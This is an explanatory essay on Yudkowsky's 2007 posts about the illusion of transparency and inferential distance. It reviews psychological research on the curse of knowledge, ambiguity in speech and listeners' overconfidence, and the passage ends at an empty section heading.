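# Yudkowsky's 2007 essays on inferential distance and the illusion of transparency

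## The 2007 posts and the research on the curse of knowledge

In October 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published three short essays about why explanations fail. They appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of human judgment that he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson and others. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded a successor, the community site LessWrong, and his older posts moved there. The three essays are now part of "the Sequences", his long series on reasoning.

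In *Illusion of Transparency*, published on 20 October, Yudkowsky argues that speakers know what they mean, hear that meaning in their own words, and so overestimate how often listeners will understand it. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, dated 22 October, is about explaining unfamiliar ideas. Inferential distance is the number of steps from what a listener already accepts to the claim being explained, where each step introduces a new concept or conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that people expect this number to be very small, and he traces the habit to life in hunter-gatherer bands. *Double Illusion of Transparency*, dated 24 October, describes a further error, in which a listener repeats an explanation back in slightly different words and the speaker takes this as proof that the listener understood.

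In *Self-Anchoring*, a shorter post published earlier on 22 October, Yudkowsky describes how people model another mind by starting from their own and correcting too little for the differences. In *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, another short post from 24 October, he advises explainers to aim several grades lower than seems necessary. He had written an introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and thought he was aiming at elementary school level. The people who thanked him for it were confused undergraduates, journalists and professors from other fields. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle told him that a paper he had aimed at outsiders became one of his most popular within his own field. These two anecdotes illustrate the mistake, but they can't show how often explainers aim too high or by how much.

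By 2007 psychologists had studied that mistake for about thirty years, and economists had named it the curse of knowledge. It is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person knows or will understand. The phrase does not appear in any of the five posts.

### Hindsight, earnings forecasts and tapped songs

Research on the curse grew out of research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group learned nothing about how the conflict ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome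 had happened, so most of them read something false. Fischhoff reports in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) that people rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, whether or not the report was true. In a further experiment, people who had been given an outcome also overestimated what others had known without it, an effect later called the curse of knowledge. Yudkowsky retold the Gurkha experiment in an earlier post, *Hindsight bias*, but credited it to a different 1975 paper, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth.

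Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists three in its atlas of replications, under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is moderately large for psychology. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find it. Both combined the replication with a question about depressive symptoms. Pinto reports no significant difference between judgments made with and without hindsight, but a small sample can produce that result even when the effect is real. Many other experiments, with other materials, have found hindsight bias, so these two failures don't overturn it, but they are a reason to treat the size of the effect as unsettled.

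Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the name "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Economists who model trade between unequally informed parties usually assume that the better-informed party can work out what the other one thinks. To test this assumption, Camerer and colleagues had 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight companies, with figures up to 1979, and predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students read the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded an asset that paid out the 51 students' average prediction. To price it correctly, a trader had to ignore the true figure and estimate what people who didn't know it would have predicted.

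The paper puts the error into a formula. Let *X* be the 1980 earnings, *I*₀ the information in the original report, and *I*₁ the same information plus the true figure. An informed person's estimate of the uninformed forecast is then

E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = *w* · E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) · E(*X* | *I*₀)

where *w* measures the strength of the curse. At *w* = 0 the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and at *w* = 1 he or she assumes that everyone has it. Suppose the uninformed students predicted $1.00 a share and the company in fact earned $2.00. A trader with *w* = 0.3 would guess that they had predicted $1.30.

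Prices settled between the two extremes. Camerer and colleagues illustrate how the curse of knowledge might arise with the report on the company Diamond Shamrock, which mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. Someone who knows about the rise sees the 30 cents as an obvious clue and can easily suppose that any careful reader would have noticed it. As a check, the researchers also asked students who did not know the 1980 figures to guess the first group's predictions. Those students made no systematic error, so the bias came from the extra knowledge and not from a general inability to guess what others think.

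Trading cut the error by about half compared with judgments that other informed students made on their own, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The proposed reason is that less biased traders made slightly more than their share of bids and offers. Feedback had no measurable effect, as 13 students who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than 19 who did not. Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives don't help either, but this goes a little beyond their design, which had no unpaid group for comparison. Their results show only that the error persists when people are paid a dollar per good guess.

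They also remark in their conclusion that the curse makes expertise seem more widely shared than it is, so experts find it hard to pass on what they know and see less need to try. This remark, made eighteen years before Yudkowsky's posts, comes close to his subject.

The best-known demonstration is an unpublished 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton. She asked some participants, the tappers, to pick a song from a list of 25 familiar ones and tap out its rhythm for a listener, who tried to name it. Tappers expected about 50% of listeners to succeed, and about 3% did. Tappers hear the tune in their heads while tapping, but listeners hear only knocks. The gap between expected and actual success is very large partly because tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, so it doesn't measure how much people overestimate their clarity in ordinary speech.

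Later experiments with muffled recordings of single words found a similar but smaller gap. Students who had just heard a clear recording of a word expected about 54% of their peers to recognise the muffled version, while students who had not heard the clear recordings recognised 19% of the muffled words. In a follow-up with only 17 participants, warning them about the bias did not shrink it, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's statement that people cannot undo an interpretation even when warned.

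### The hidden candle

Yudkowsky reached the subject through the psychology of language. All five works he cites in *Illusion of Transparency* are by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, alone or with a co-author, and most of them concern how people judge whether others will understand ambiguous words. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* and *Double Illusion of Transparency* cite no experiments and are based on earlier posts, an evolutionary argument and his own experience.

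Yudkowsky's *Self-Anchoring* gives the fullest account of how the error might arise in the mind. It describes an experiment by Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues (2000) in which a participant sat in front of an array of objects, facing a "director" who said which ones to move. The participant could see every object and could tell that some were hidden from the director. Three of the objects were candles of different sizes, and the smallest was hidden. When the director said to put the small candle next to the truck, he or she could only have meant the medium candle, the smaller of the two the director could see.

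Keysar and colleagues tracked the participants' eyes because earlier work had shown that people look at an object almost as soon as they take a phrase to refer to it. Participants looked at the candle hidden from the director an average of 1,487 milliseconds before they settled on the right one. Yudkowsky infers that they first worked out the meaning from their own knowledge and only then allowed for what the director could see.

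This reading is reasonable, but it has two limits. The hidden candle fits the words "small candle" better than any other object in the array, so some of those early looks may reflect a quick match between word and object, made before the listener had considered what the director knew. Also, the listener in Yudkowsky's account is delayed but still gets it right. The essays' argument requires an error that remains after people have done their best to correct it, and a delay is weaker evidence than that.

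Yudkowsky offers two explanations for such an error. One is under-adjustment, in which people start from their own view, move toward the other person's, and stop too early. The other comes from a conference poster by Barr (2003), who argued that people's own knowledge contaminates their picture of the other mind from the start, and that they cannot remove it completely. Yudkowsky writes that we step into other people's shoes but "keep our own socks on".

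Yudkowsky treats the choice between the two accounts, insufficient adjustment and contamination, as unimportant because the outcome is the same. It probably does matter to anyone who wants to explain things better. If people stop adjusting too early, more time or a stronger reason to try should bring them closer to the truth. If their own knowledge has contaminated their judgment, effort helps only as far as they can tell which of their thoughts depend on that knowledge, and a safer remedy is to try the explanation on someone who lacks it. The eye movements fit both accounts. The paid students in the earnings experiment still made the error, which perhaps favours contamination, but the evidence is weak because there was no unpaid comparison group.

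### Another illusion of transparency

The term "illusion of transparency" has a different meaning in much of psychology. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec used it in 1998 for people's tendency to overestimate how visible their feelings and other inner states are. A nervous speaker may believe the whole room can see that they are nervous. In a study of lying that the blog Farnam Street summarises, participants expected others to catch about half of their lies, but others caught about a quarter, no better than chance.

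In Yudkowsky's essays, the illusion of transparency is a speaker's mistaken belief that listeners understand what the speaker means. His usage is closer to the title of a 1994 paper by Keysar that he cites, "The Illusory Transparency of Intention". This error and the one Gilovich studied may well share a cause, since in both cases people start from what is vivid to them. But Gilovich's liars wanted to hide something, whereas Yudkowsky describes speakers who want to be understood, and an observer can fail to read someone's face and still understand what they say. Evidence that people overestimate how visible their nervousness is therefore supports the essays only indirectly.

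### False beliefs in adults

*Self-Anchoring* opens with a well-known test of young children. A child sees candy in a box and sees that Sally sees it too. After Sally leaves, the experimenter replaces the candy with pencils. When asked what Sally thinks is in the box, the youngest children answer "pencils", and children over four answer "candy". Susan Birch and Paul Bloom wanted to know whether a sensitive enough measure would show a trace of the same difficulty in adults.

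In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom told adults about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers. Participants estimated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each one. One group knew only that the violin had been moved to another container. A second group knew that it was in the red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, and they gave a higher chance that Vicki would look there than the first group did. A third group was told that the violin was in a purple container, where Vicki had no particular reason to look, and this knowledge had no detectable effect on their estimates. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults are biased by what they know when they can see a plausible reason for the other person to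 act in line with it.

Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven larger experiments and estimated the effect at less than half the size Birch and Bloom had reported. They also noted that the estimates for the purple container may have been too close to zero to fall further, which leaves the claim about plausibility uncertain.

Students have also tried more than once to repeat the study. In *Eleven years of student replication projects*, Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) gathered 176 replications by students in a graduate methods course and judged 49% successful. They include an attempt at the Birch and Bloom study, which FORRT's entry on the paper lists as a failure. A single student project is weak evidence when about half of the collected projects failed. Boyce and colleagues also found that replications succeeded especially often when the original effect was large and when the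 design tested the same people in every condition, whereas Birch and Bloom compared separate groups. The seven experiments of 2014 should count the most, and they indicate a real but small effect.

This weakens the claim that adults' private knowledge substantially distorts their predictions of where a person with a false belief will look. It also makes the curse of knowledge less convincing as the main reason young children fail such tests. The earnings experiment and the tapping study are largely unaffected, because they allow a comparison between what informed people expected of uninformed people and what the uninformed people actually did. They don't depend on a slight difference between two groups' guesses about a fictional girl. Keysar's work on speakers, which Yudkowsky relies on most, allows the same comparison.

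## How speakers and listeners both overrate understanding

Suppose someone looks at a picture of a man running after a woman who is riding a bicycle, and then reads aloud the sentence "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle." The speaker doesn't think of the other meaning, in which the man is cycling, and so expects the sentence to be just as clear to a listener who hasn't seen the picture. This is the illusion Yudkowsky describes in *Illusion of Transparency*. He adds that writers make the same mistake when they reread their own work, because what they meant guides their reading.

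Keysar (1998) argues in *Language Users as Problem Solvers* that people quickly interpret words from their own point of view, rather than first perceiving neutral words and then considering what they could mean. Once they have an interpretation, it seems to be what the words mean. Allowing for what another person knows is slower and takes effort, and people often do too little of it. Keysar's example is a radio interview in which Terry Gross asked the actor Peter O'Toole, who had been busy with his memoirs, how much he was acting now. He replied that he was not acting at all, just sitting there with headphones on, trying to answer her questions. Unless O'Toole was joking, each of them had noticed only one meaning of the question.

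### Sarcasm and a forgotten idiom

In the first experiment Yudkowsky cites, June recommends a restaurant to Mark, who eats there and leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Keysar told one group of subjects that the food and service had been poor, and 59% thought Mark was being sarcastic and that June would notice. He told another group that the dinner had been excellent, and only 3% thought June would hear sarcasm. June received the same message in both versions and didn't know how the dinner had gone, so Keysar argues that the two groups should have given the same answer about her.

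The subjects might have imagined a sarcastic tone of voice, so Keysar had Mark leave a written note instead. The difference between the groups remained. In another version, Mark disliked the restaurant but wanted to spare June's feelings, and subjects rated June as no more likely to perceive sarcasm than when he had enjoyed the meal. Their judgment of June depended on the meaning they thought Mark wanted to convey rather than on the quality of the dinner. The effect was larger when subjects had to answer quickly, as one would expect if allowing for June's ignorance takes time.

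Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000), in *Illusory transparency revisited*, repeated the experiment with the original stories and found the same effect, but they disagreed about its cause. They added stories that left out the private information, and readers of these were just as likely to judge the remarks sarcastic as readers who knew that things had gone badly. They conclude that readers assume characters behave cooperatively and rationally, so a character who wants to be sarcastic will choose words that his friend will recognise as sarcastic. When a story gave the character a reason to hide his meaning, readers used the private information appropriately. In a follow-up, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* (2000), they also suggest that subjects could tell from the experiments which answers the researchers wanted. A commenter on *Illusion of Transparency* similarly argues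 that because Mark knows June and the subjects don't, his choice of words is evidence of how she will take them.

This is a serious objection, and it also applies to the note and the white lie, since a sensible person telling a white lie picks words that will pass as sincere. One later result counts against it. Klin and Weingartner (2009), in *Who Knows What?*, found that readers still made the error when a message written for one character was read by another. The writer could not have chosen words to suit someone they weren't addressing. Even so, the restaurant study has no real June whose reaction could settle the matter, so it shows that people expect intentions to be easy to recover but can't show how often they are wrong.

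The second experiment has no speaker, so it avoids the problem of Mark's motives. Keysar and Bridget Bly taught some people the real meaning of the obsolete English idiom "the goose hangs high", that the future looks good, and taught others that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that someone who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning it had been taught. Each also rated that meaning as making much more sense than its opposite.

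Some of this may be reasonable, because if idioms usually hint at their meanings, learning what an idiom means is weak evidence of what a stranger would guess. But the more people used the idiom with the meaning they had learned, the less sense the other meaning made to them, even though repeated use gave them no new evidence about strangers. Keysar thinks the same thing happens with idioms still in use. English speakers find it obvious that "going against the wind" should mean doing something the hard way, even though a headwind helps a plane take off and commuters are glad to travel against the traffic.

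### Speakers and overhearers

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) compared what speakers expected with what real listeners understood. Forty speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey the meaning that the researchers had assigned to each sentence. Twelve had ambiguous grammar, like the one about the bicycle, and four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses." Although the researchers had told the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, the speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%.

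*Illusion of Transparency* also breaks the speakers' errors down by type. Listeners misunderstood 39 of every 100 sentences, and speakers thought about 18 of those (46%) had been understood. Listeners understood the other 61, and speakers thought about 7 of those (12%) had been misunderstood. Random misjudgment would have produced similar rates of both errors.

News reports at the time got the 46% the wrong way round. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, and the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 46% of the time. But the other figures show that the error rate was 25%, since speakers thought 72 sentences in 100 had succeeded and were wrong about 18 of those.

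A second experiment by Keysar and Henly showed that the curse of knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the speakers' error. They played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them what each speaker had meant. These overhearers guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly less than the true 61%, so knowing the meaning was not enough to produce overestimation. It may still have raised their guesses, because people who heard the recordings without knowing the meaning might have guessed lower than 56%.

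Keysar suggested that speakers have an illusion of control, meaning that they overrate how far their own actions determine an outcome. He compared them to people who keep a lottery ticket because they picked the numbers, even when they could swap it for one with better odds. People who only watch don't overrate those tickets, just as the overhearers didn't overrate how well the speakers were understood. He also told the Chicago Maroon that speaking takes mental effort, which may leave less for judging the result, and that speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make their meaning clear.

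The point about pauses and stresses probably has the best support. Schonwlad reports that overestimation was more common with ambiguous grammar than with ambiguous words. Anne Henly's explanation was that speakers realised they could not use intonation to show a listener which kind of letter they meant. A general feeling of control would presumably have raised their estimates for both kinds of sentence. If Henly is right, the curse of knowledge still applies, but more narrowly. Speakers hear a pause clearly because they know where they meant to put it, while overhearers know the meaning but have to find the pause in the recording.

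*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2011) gives another reason to doubt that knowing the intended meaning is enough to explain why speakers overrate how well they are understood. Speakers in the study tried to convey one of four meanings of an everyday phrase. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express irritation that someone is late, friendly interest, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. A speaker knows the intended meaning equally well whoever is listening, but speakers overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. Married people expected their spouses to understand more than strangers would, but the spouses did no better. With only 24 couples, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for spouses, but the speakers clearly expected a larger advantage than they had.

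In another experiment, Savitsky and colleagues had participants follow instructions from either a friend or a stranger, using an array of objects like the one with the hidden candle. Participants looked at the hidden object about equally often in both cases. With a friend, however, they were slower to correct themselves and picked up the wrong object in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. This fits the under-adjustment account and suggests that people try less hard to adjust when they expect the other person to think as they do.

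### Bayes's theorem and the yellow fruit

In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky considers what happens when the listener answers. In December 2002 he had been telling people in an online chat channel that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference. One enthusiastic regular listener went around repeating Yudkowsky's phrase that Bayes's theorem was "the secret of the universe". When this man failed to follow a point, Yudkowsky took him into a private chat and went back through the prerequisites until he reached the theorem itself. The man could not work out p(*b*|*y*), the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana, and kept confusing it with p(*y*|*b*), the probability that a banana is yellow.

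Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 20% of the fruit in a shop are bananas, and that 90% of the bananas and 10% of the other fruit are yellow. Then p(*y*|*b*) is 0.90. Bayes's theorem gives the other probability:

p(*b*|*y*) = p(*y*|*b*) · p(*b*) / p(*y*) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Out of 100 pieces of fruit, 18 are yellow bananas and 8 are other yellow fruit, so 18 of the 26 yellow pieces are bananas. A listener who confuses the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana with the probability that a banana is yellow will answer 90%.

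This listener and one who understands the theorem can both say that Bayes's theorem is the secret of the universe, and can both say in their own words that seeing the colour should change one's belief about the fruit. A reply is evidence of understanding only if someone who understands is more likely to give it than someone who doesn't, and the two are about equally likely to give these replies. Asking for the number separates them, because one will answer 69% and the other 90%.

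The explainer has to choose the question with some care. If only 2.5% of the other fruit were yellow, 20% of all the fruit would be yellow, the same as the share of bananas. Both probabilities would then be 0.90, and the confused listener would give the right answer. A practical exercise can therefore fail to reveal a misunderstanding, just as repetition does, unless the explainer has some idea of what the misunderstanding might be.

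Yudkowsky mistakenly assumed that his own words were clear, and then that the other man's were too. He already knew that students rephrase what their teachers say, but he thought they did this deliberately to get good grades, so he didn't expect it from someone he wasn't grading. He hadn't considered that a sincere listener could do the same without knowing it.

The story is a single case, and the person who made the mistake told it from memory almost five years later. But experiments can test the second part of the mistake, because an explainer who hears a reply becomes a listener. If listeners in general overrate how well they understand, explainers are likely to overrate how well they understand the replies they get.

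### What listeners believe

In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues studied sarcasm in e-mail. Writers overestimated how often readers would detect it, and readers overestimated how often they had. Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, point out that the curse of knowledge explains the readers' error less well than the writers', because readers did not know what the writer meant.

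Lau and colleagues then measured both sides of the same exchange. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back and used 12 phrases, again with four possible meanings each. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They thought they were right 85% of the time, an overestimate of 41 points, and speakers thought the listeners were right 70% of the time, an overestimate of 26 points. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy on either side, so neither speakers nor listeners could have used it to tell which phrases had been misunderstood.

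In 61% of cases both people believed that they had succeeded, and in 48% of those cases they were both wrong. So in nearly three exchanges out of ten, the listener misunderstood and neither person saw any reason to check. This is close to the situation in Yudkowsky's story, but it arose in a different way. In the double illusion of transparency, the listener's reply misleads the speaker. The listeners in this experiment gave no replies, so the two people were overconfident separately. If they had formed their beliefs independently, both would still have expected success about 60% of the time (70% of 85%).

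Earlier evidence on listeners' replies supports Yudkowsky more directly. Listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. The Chicago Maroon quotes the two psychologists' conclusion that speakers may therefore learn little about their own ambiguity from listeners' feedback.

Lau and colleagues also played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans did better than chance, presumably because tone of voice carries some meaning across languages, but they still believed they had understood far more than they had. The Mandarin speakers guessed that such listeners would be right 50% of the time, but the true figure was 35%.

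*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) found that Italian and Mandarin speakers both overestimated their understanding more when they heard a language close to their own. Participants listened to either Spanish, which is closely related to Italian, or the Northern Jiangsu dialect of Chinese, which is closer to Mandarin, and guessed which of four meanings the speaker intended. Both groups heard the same recordings, and native Spanish speakers were tested on the Spanish ones for comparison.

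| Listeners | Language heard | Thought they were right | Were right | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 85% | 44% | 41 |
| Americans (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 54% | 26% | 28 |
| Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 83% | 30% | 53 |
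| Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 77% | 32% | 45 |
| Spanish speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 89% | 42% | 48 |

The size of these gaps depends partly on the task. People generally overestimate how well they do on hard tasks, and someone who is right 40% of the time has much more room to guess too high than too low. But Ren and colleagues point out that difficulty can't explain the effect of a language being close to one's own. The Italians found Spanish easier than the Chinese dialect, so they should have overestimated less with Spanish, but they overestimated more.

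Ren and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence, and the difference between the languages disappears when they control for it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because being confident in an answer is nearly the same as believing it is right. They also say that recognising some of the words makes listeners overconfident. But every listener saw a translation of each sentence before hearing it, so those who heard the close language didn't need to recognise any words to know what the sentence meant. The familiar sound of the language alone may have made them feel that they understood the speaker.

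Yudkowsky's enthusiastic listener was perhaps in a similar position, since he knew the phrases and the general idea but could not use the theorem. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments were about languages, not subjects like probability. The researchers offer another explanation that applies to listeners in any language. Once people settle on one of the four meanings, they may think too little about whether the speaker intended one of the other three. This resembles Keysar's account of the speaker's error, except that the listener chooses an interpretation without knowing whether it is right.

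### Conversation and repair

Listeners in most of these experiments could not ask what the speaker meant, as they can in ordinary conversation. Speakers in conversation can also watch for confusion and try again, a process linguists call repair. Lau and colleagues therefore think their results apply directly to one-way communication such as e-mails, voicemails, letters and lectures, but only tentatively to conversation, where feedback probably reduces misunderstanding.

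They still expect some of the illusion to persist in conversation. Their participants were warned that every phrase was ambiguous, and people in ordinary conversation aren't. Keysar made the same argument about the sentences he and Henly assigned to their speakers. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to phrases that are in fact ambiguous. The researchers chose theirs for that reason, so the error rates in these experiments don't measure how often everyday remarks are misunderstood.

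Lau and colleagues also observe that research on repair rarely checks whether people end up understanding each other correctly. They cite a 2010 study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift, when the stakes were high and the interns could talk to each other. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information the departing intern considered most important. Yet both rated the handovers as good. Some of these cases may reflect different opinions about what mattered most rather than misunderstanding.

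Replies can also be ambiguous. Lau and colleagues tell the story of Y. Bassok, who was booking a ticket by phone. When the travel agent asked for his first initial, he said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised that she had heard "why", corrected her and spelled out his surname, ending with the letters O and K. She said "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass. He noticed the first misunderstanding because her answer made no sense as a reply to what he had meant. He missed the second because "OK" was what he would have expected to hear if she had taken the name down correctly.

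## Inferential distance and where an explanation must begin

In all of these mix-ups, the listener gives the words a meaning the speaker did not intend. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* describes a different failure, in which the listener knows exactly what a sentence means but has no reason to believe it, because the argument for it depends on things the listener has never learned. The listener would still lack that knowledge even if a pause or a better word removed every ambiguity.

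Yudkowsky traces this failure to the ancestral environment, the hunter-gatherer setting in which human minds are thought to have evolved. He argues that people lived in bands of at most 200 without writing, so everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink water. Explanations usually needed only one step. In such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot, and anyone who failed to see something obvious was an idiot or being stubborn.

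Yudkowsky thinks people still expect conclusions to be one inferential step from what everybody knows, although modern conclusions can be a hundred steps away. Explainers go back a single step when they need to go back two or more, listeners expect to see the point at once, and each side thinks badly of the other. He believes this expectation, together with self-anchoring and the illusion of transparency, explains much of the trouble scientists have in talking to the public and to scientists in other fields.

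Acton's *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance* (2017) describes a person's beliefs as a network in which some depend on others. Suppose belief D depends on B, and B depends on A. Someone who accepts only A is two steps from D, while someone who accepts B is one step away. The distance to a claim therefore depends on what the listener already believes.

The inferential distance also depends on how the subject is explained. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled Richard Dawkins saying that a modern person could give Aristotle a tutorial, and thought that a lesson on evolution would first require a lot of anatomy, geography, zoology and botany. Another replied that evolution might be the easiest thing to teach him, since it is inevitable wherever there is variation and selection. The two commenters probably had different goals. Aristotle could learn in an afternoon how species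 might change, but he would need to learn much more to have good reason to believe that they had changed.

### "The simplest explanation"

Yudkowsky's main example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This will persuade a physicist, who has learned from the history of physics how much simple theories have achieved. Other people understand the phrase but give it little weight, because simplicity hasn't helped them much with office politics or a broken car. They decide that the biologist is too in love with the theory to consider others, while the biologist decides that non-scientists are idiots.

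Yudkowsky doesn't list what these listeners are missing. They would need roughly the following:

1. What the theory claims. Offspring vary, parents pass on some of the differences, and differences that help survival and reproduction become more common.
2. What any rival theory would also have to explain, such as the order of fossils in the rocks and the matching bones in a bat's wing and a human hand.
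3. What counts as evidence, and why some kinds of evidence are worth more than others.
4. What scientists mean by "simple". A simple theory makes few independent assumptions, even if it takes a long time to explain.
5. Why simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true. Each extra assumption might be false, and a theory with enough adjustable assumptions can fit any facts at all.
6. Why the alternative the listener prefers needs more assumptions than it seems to.

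A biologist would probably remember to explain natural selection and describe the fossils. The ideas about evidence and simplicity are easier to leave out, because biologists use them constantly and rarely have to defend them. LessWrong's wiki page *Inferential Distance* likewise says that someone without a science background needs to know what evidence is before hearing the evidence for evolution, and that a short conversation is unlikely to be enough.

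One commenter objected that a young-earth creationist may understand all this and still reply that "God did it" is simpler. Others answered that an all-powerful mind is a very complex assumption, even though the sentence is short. But another commenter noted that people who already believe in God don't have to add that assumption. They can therefore accept the biologist's rule about simplicity and still reach the opposite answer.

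This objection shows that inferential distance does not explain every rejection of evolution. The creationist holds a belief that conflicts with the biologist's, and adding intermediate steps to the explanation won't remove it. The biologist has to argue about that belief directly, or offer evidence that someone who holds it should accept. The example also suggests that Yudkowsky goes too far in calling simplicity a knockdown argument for evolution, since simplicity can decide only between theories that fit the facts about equally well.

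An explainer can try to tell whether a listener disagrees or hasn't understood by asking the listener to restate the argument and say which premise is wrong. A listener who can do this accurately is disagreeing, and the explainer should consider that the listener may be right. Without a test like this, an explainer could blame every disagreement on inferential distance.

### Finding the starting point

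Yudkowsky recommends going back far enough to start "from what the audience already knows or accepts", then laying out the steps from there. He adds that explainers shouldn't visibly give an argument more weight than the audience has reason to give it so far.

Yudkowsky also warns people explaining an idea not to hint that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because it will sound condescending. One commenter wrote that not having this advice had earned them a "most condescending statement of the day award" in a laboratory. A Mormon commenter described a related difficulty with people who often asked whether he expected to get his own planet after death. The question contained a small truth and at least three large mistakes, but if he replied that he had to explain some other doctrines first, he sounded as if he were trying to convert them.

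The trap may be avoidable. Another commenter suggested telling the listener that evolution sounded crazy to the speaker too at first, and that it takes a long time to explain because it has many unfamiliar parts. This answer admits the distance but attributes it to the topic. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it on a sceptical listener.

Finding out what the audience already knows is harder. One commenter explained programming to a manager by comparing source code to a job specification and functions to employees, which he could do because he knew what managers know. Pupils in a class know different things, so a teacher has to choose which of them to aim at, and a textbook writer can't see the readers at all. Listeners may also fail to notice that they haven't understood. One listener described a biochemistry lecture on predicting a protein's function from its resemblance to other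 proteins. The idea seemed logical, so the listener guessed at the missing parts, and discovered only when asking questions at the end that they had understood almost none of the lecture.

A commenter proposed that anyone who can't explain an idea to a layperson, given enough time, doesn't understand it. Another disagreed, saying that a distinguished mathematics professor may be worse at teaching arithmetic to eight-year-olds than an experienced schoolteacher, because the schoolteacher knows more about them. Research on what psychologists call the expert blind spot supports the second view.

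*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems by how hard their students would find them. Some problems were equations, and others asked the same kind of question in words. High-school teachers expected equations to be easier, reasoning that students must translate a word problem into an equation to solve it. But students who had completed a year of algebra solved more than half of the word problems and fewer than 30% of the equations. The high-school teachers' ranking had no relation to the students' results. Middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, came close to the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match).

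The two groups of teachers also taught children of different ages, which might account for some of the difference. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reduces this problem, because its 48 participants were still in training. Whatever they planned to teach, those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

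These studies come closest to testing Yudkowsky's claim, but they measure something slightly different. The teachers put steps in the wrong order rather than leaving them out, treating equations as the starting point when their students found words easier. A direct test would ask explainers to predict how many steps a listener needs, then compare that prediction with the actual number. It would be hard to design because no rule determines what counts as one step, and an expert may grasp immediately what a beginner has to work through in ten stages.

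One commenter thought the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had already named the right distance, one inferential step, with his term "zone of proximal development." Vygotsky used it for what a child can't yet do alone but can do with help. The two ideas give teachers similar advice, but with good help a child might manage several steps at once. Vygotsky was also concerned with what learners can do, whereas Yudkowsky's listener might follow every step and still have to decide whether to believe the conclusion. The zone is more practical in one way, because a teacher can find its edge by offering help and seeing whether it works, without counting steps.

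Nathan and colleagues give another example, the "New Math" of the 1950s, in which American academics redesigned school mathematics around set theory and number theory, the foundations on which universities organised the subject. The new curriculum went back about as far as logic allows, and it failed, in their view because its designers had given little thought to how children learn. The first premise of a proof may be quite unfamiliar to the listener, so going back further helps only if it leads to something the listener already knows.

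### Shared knowledge and shamans

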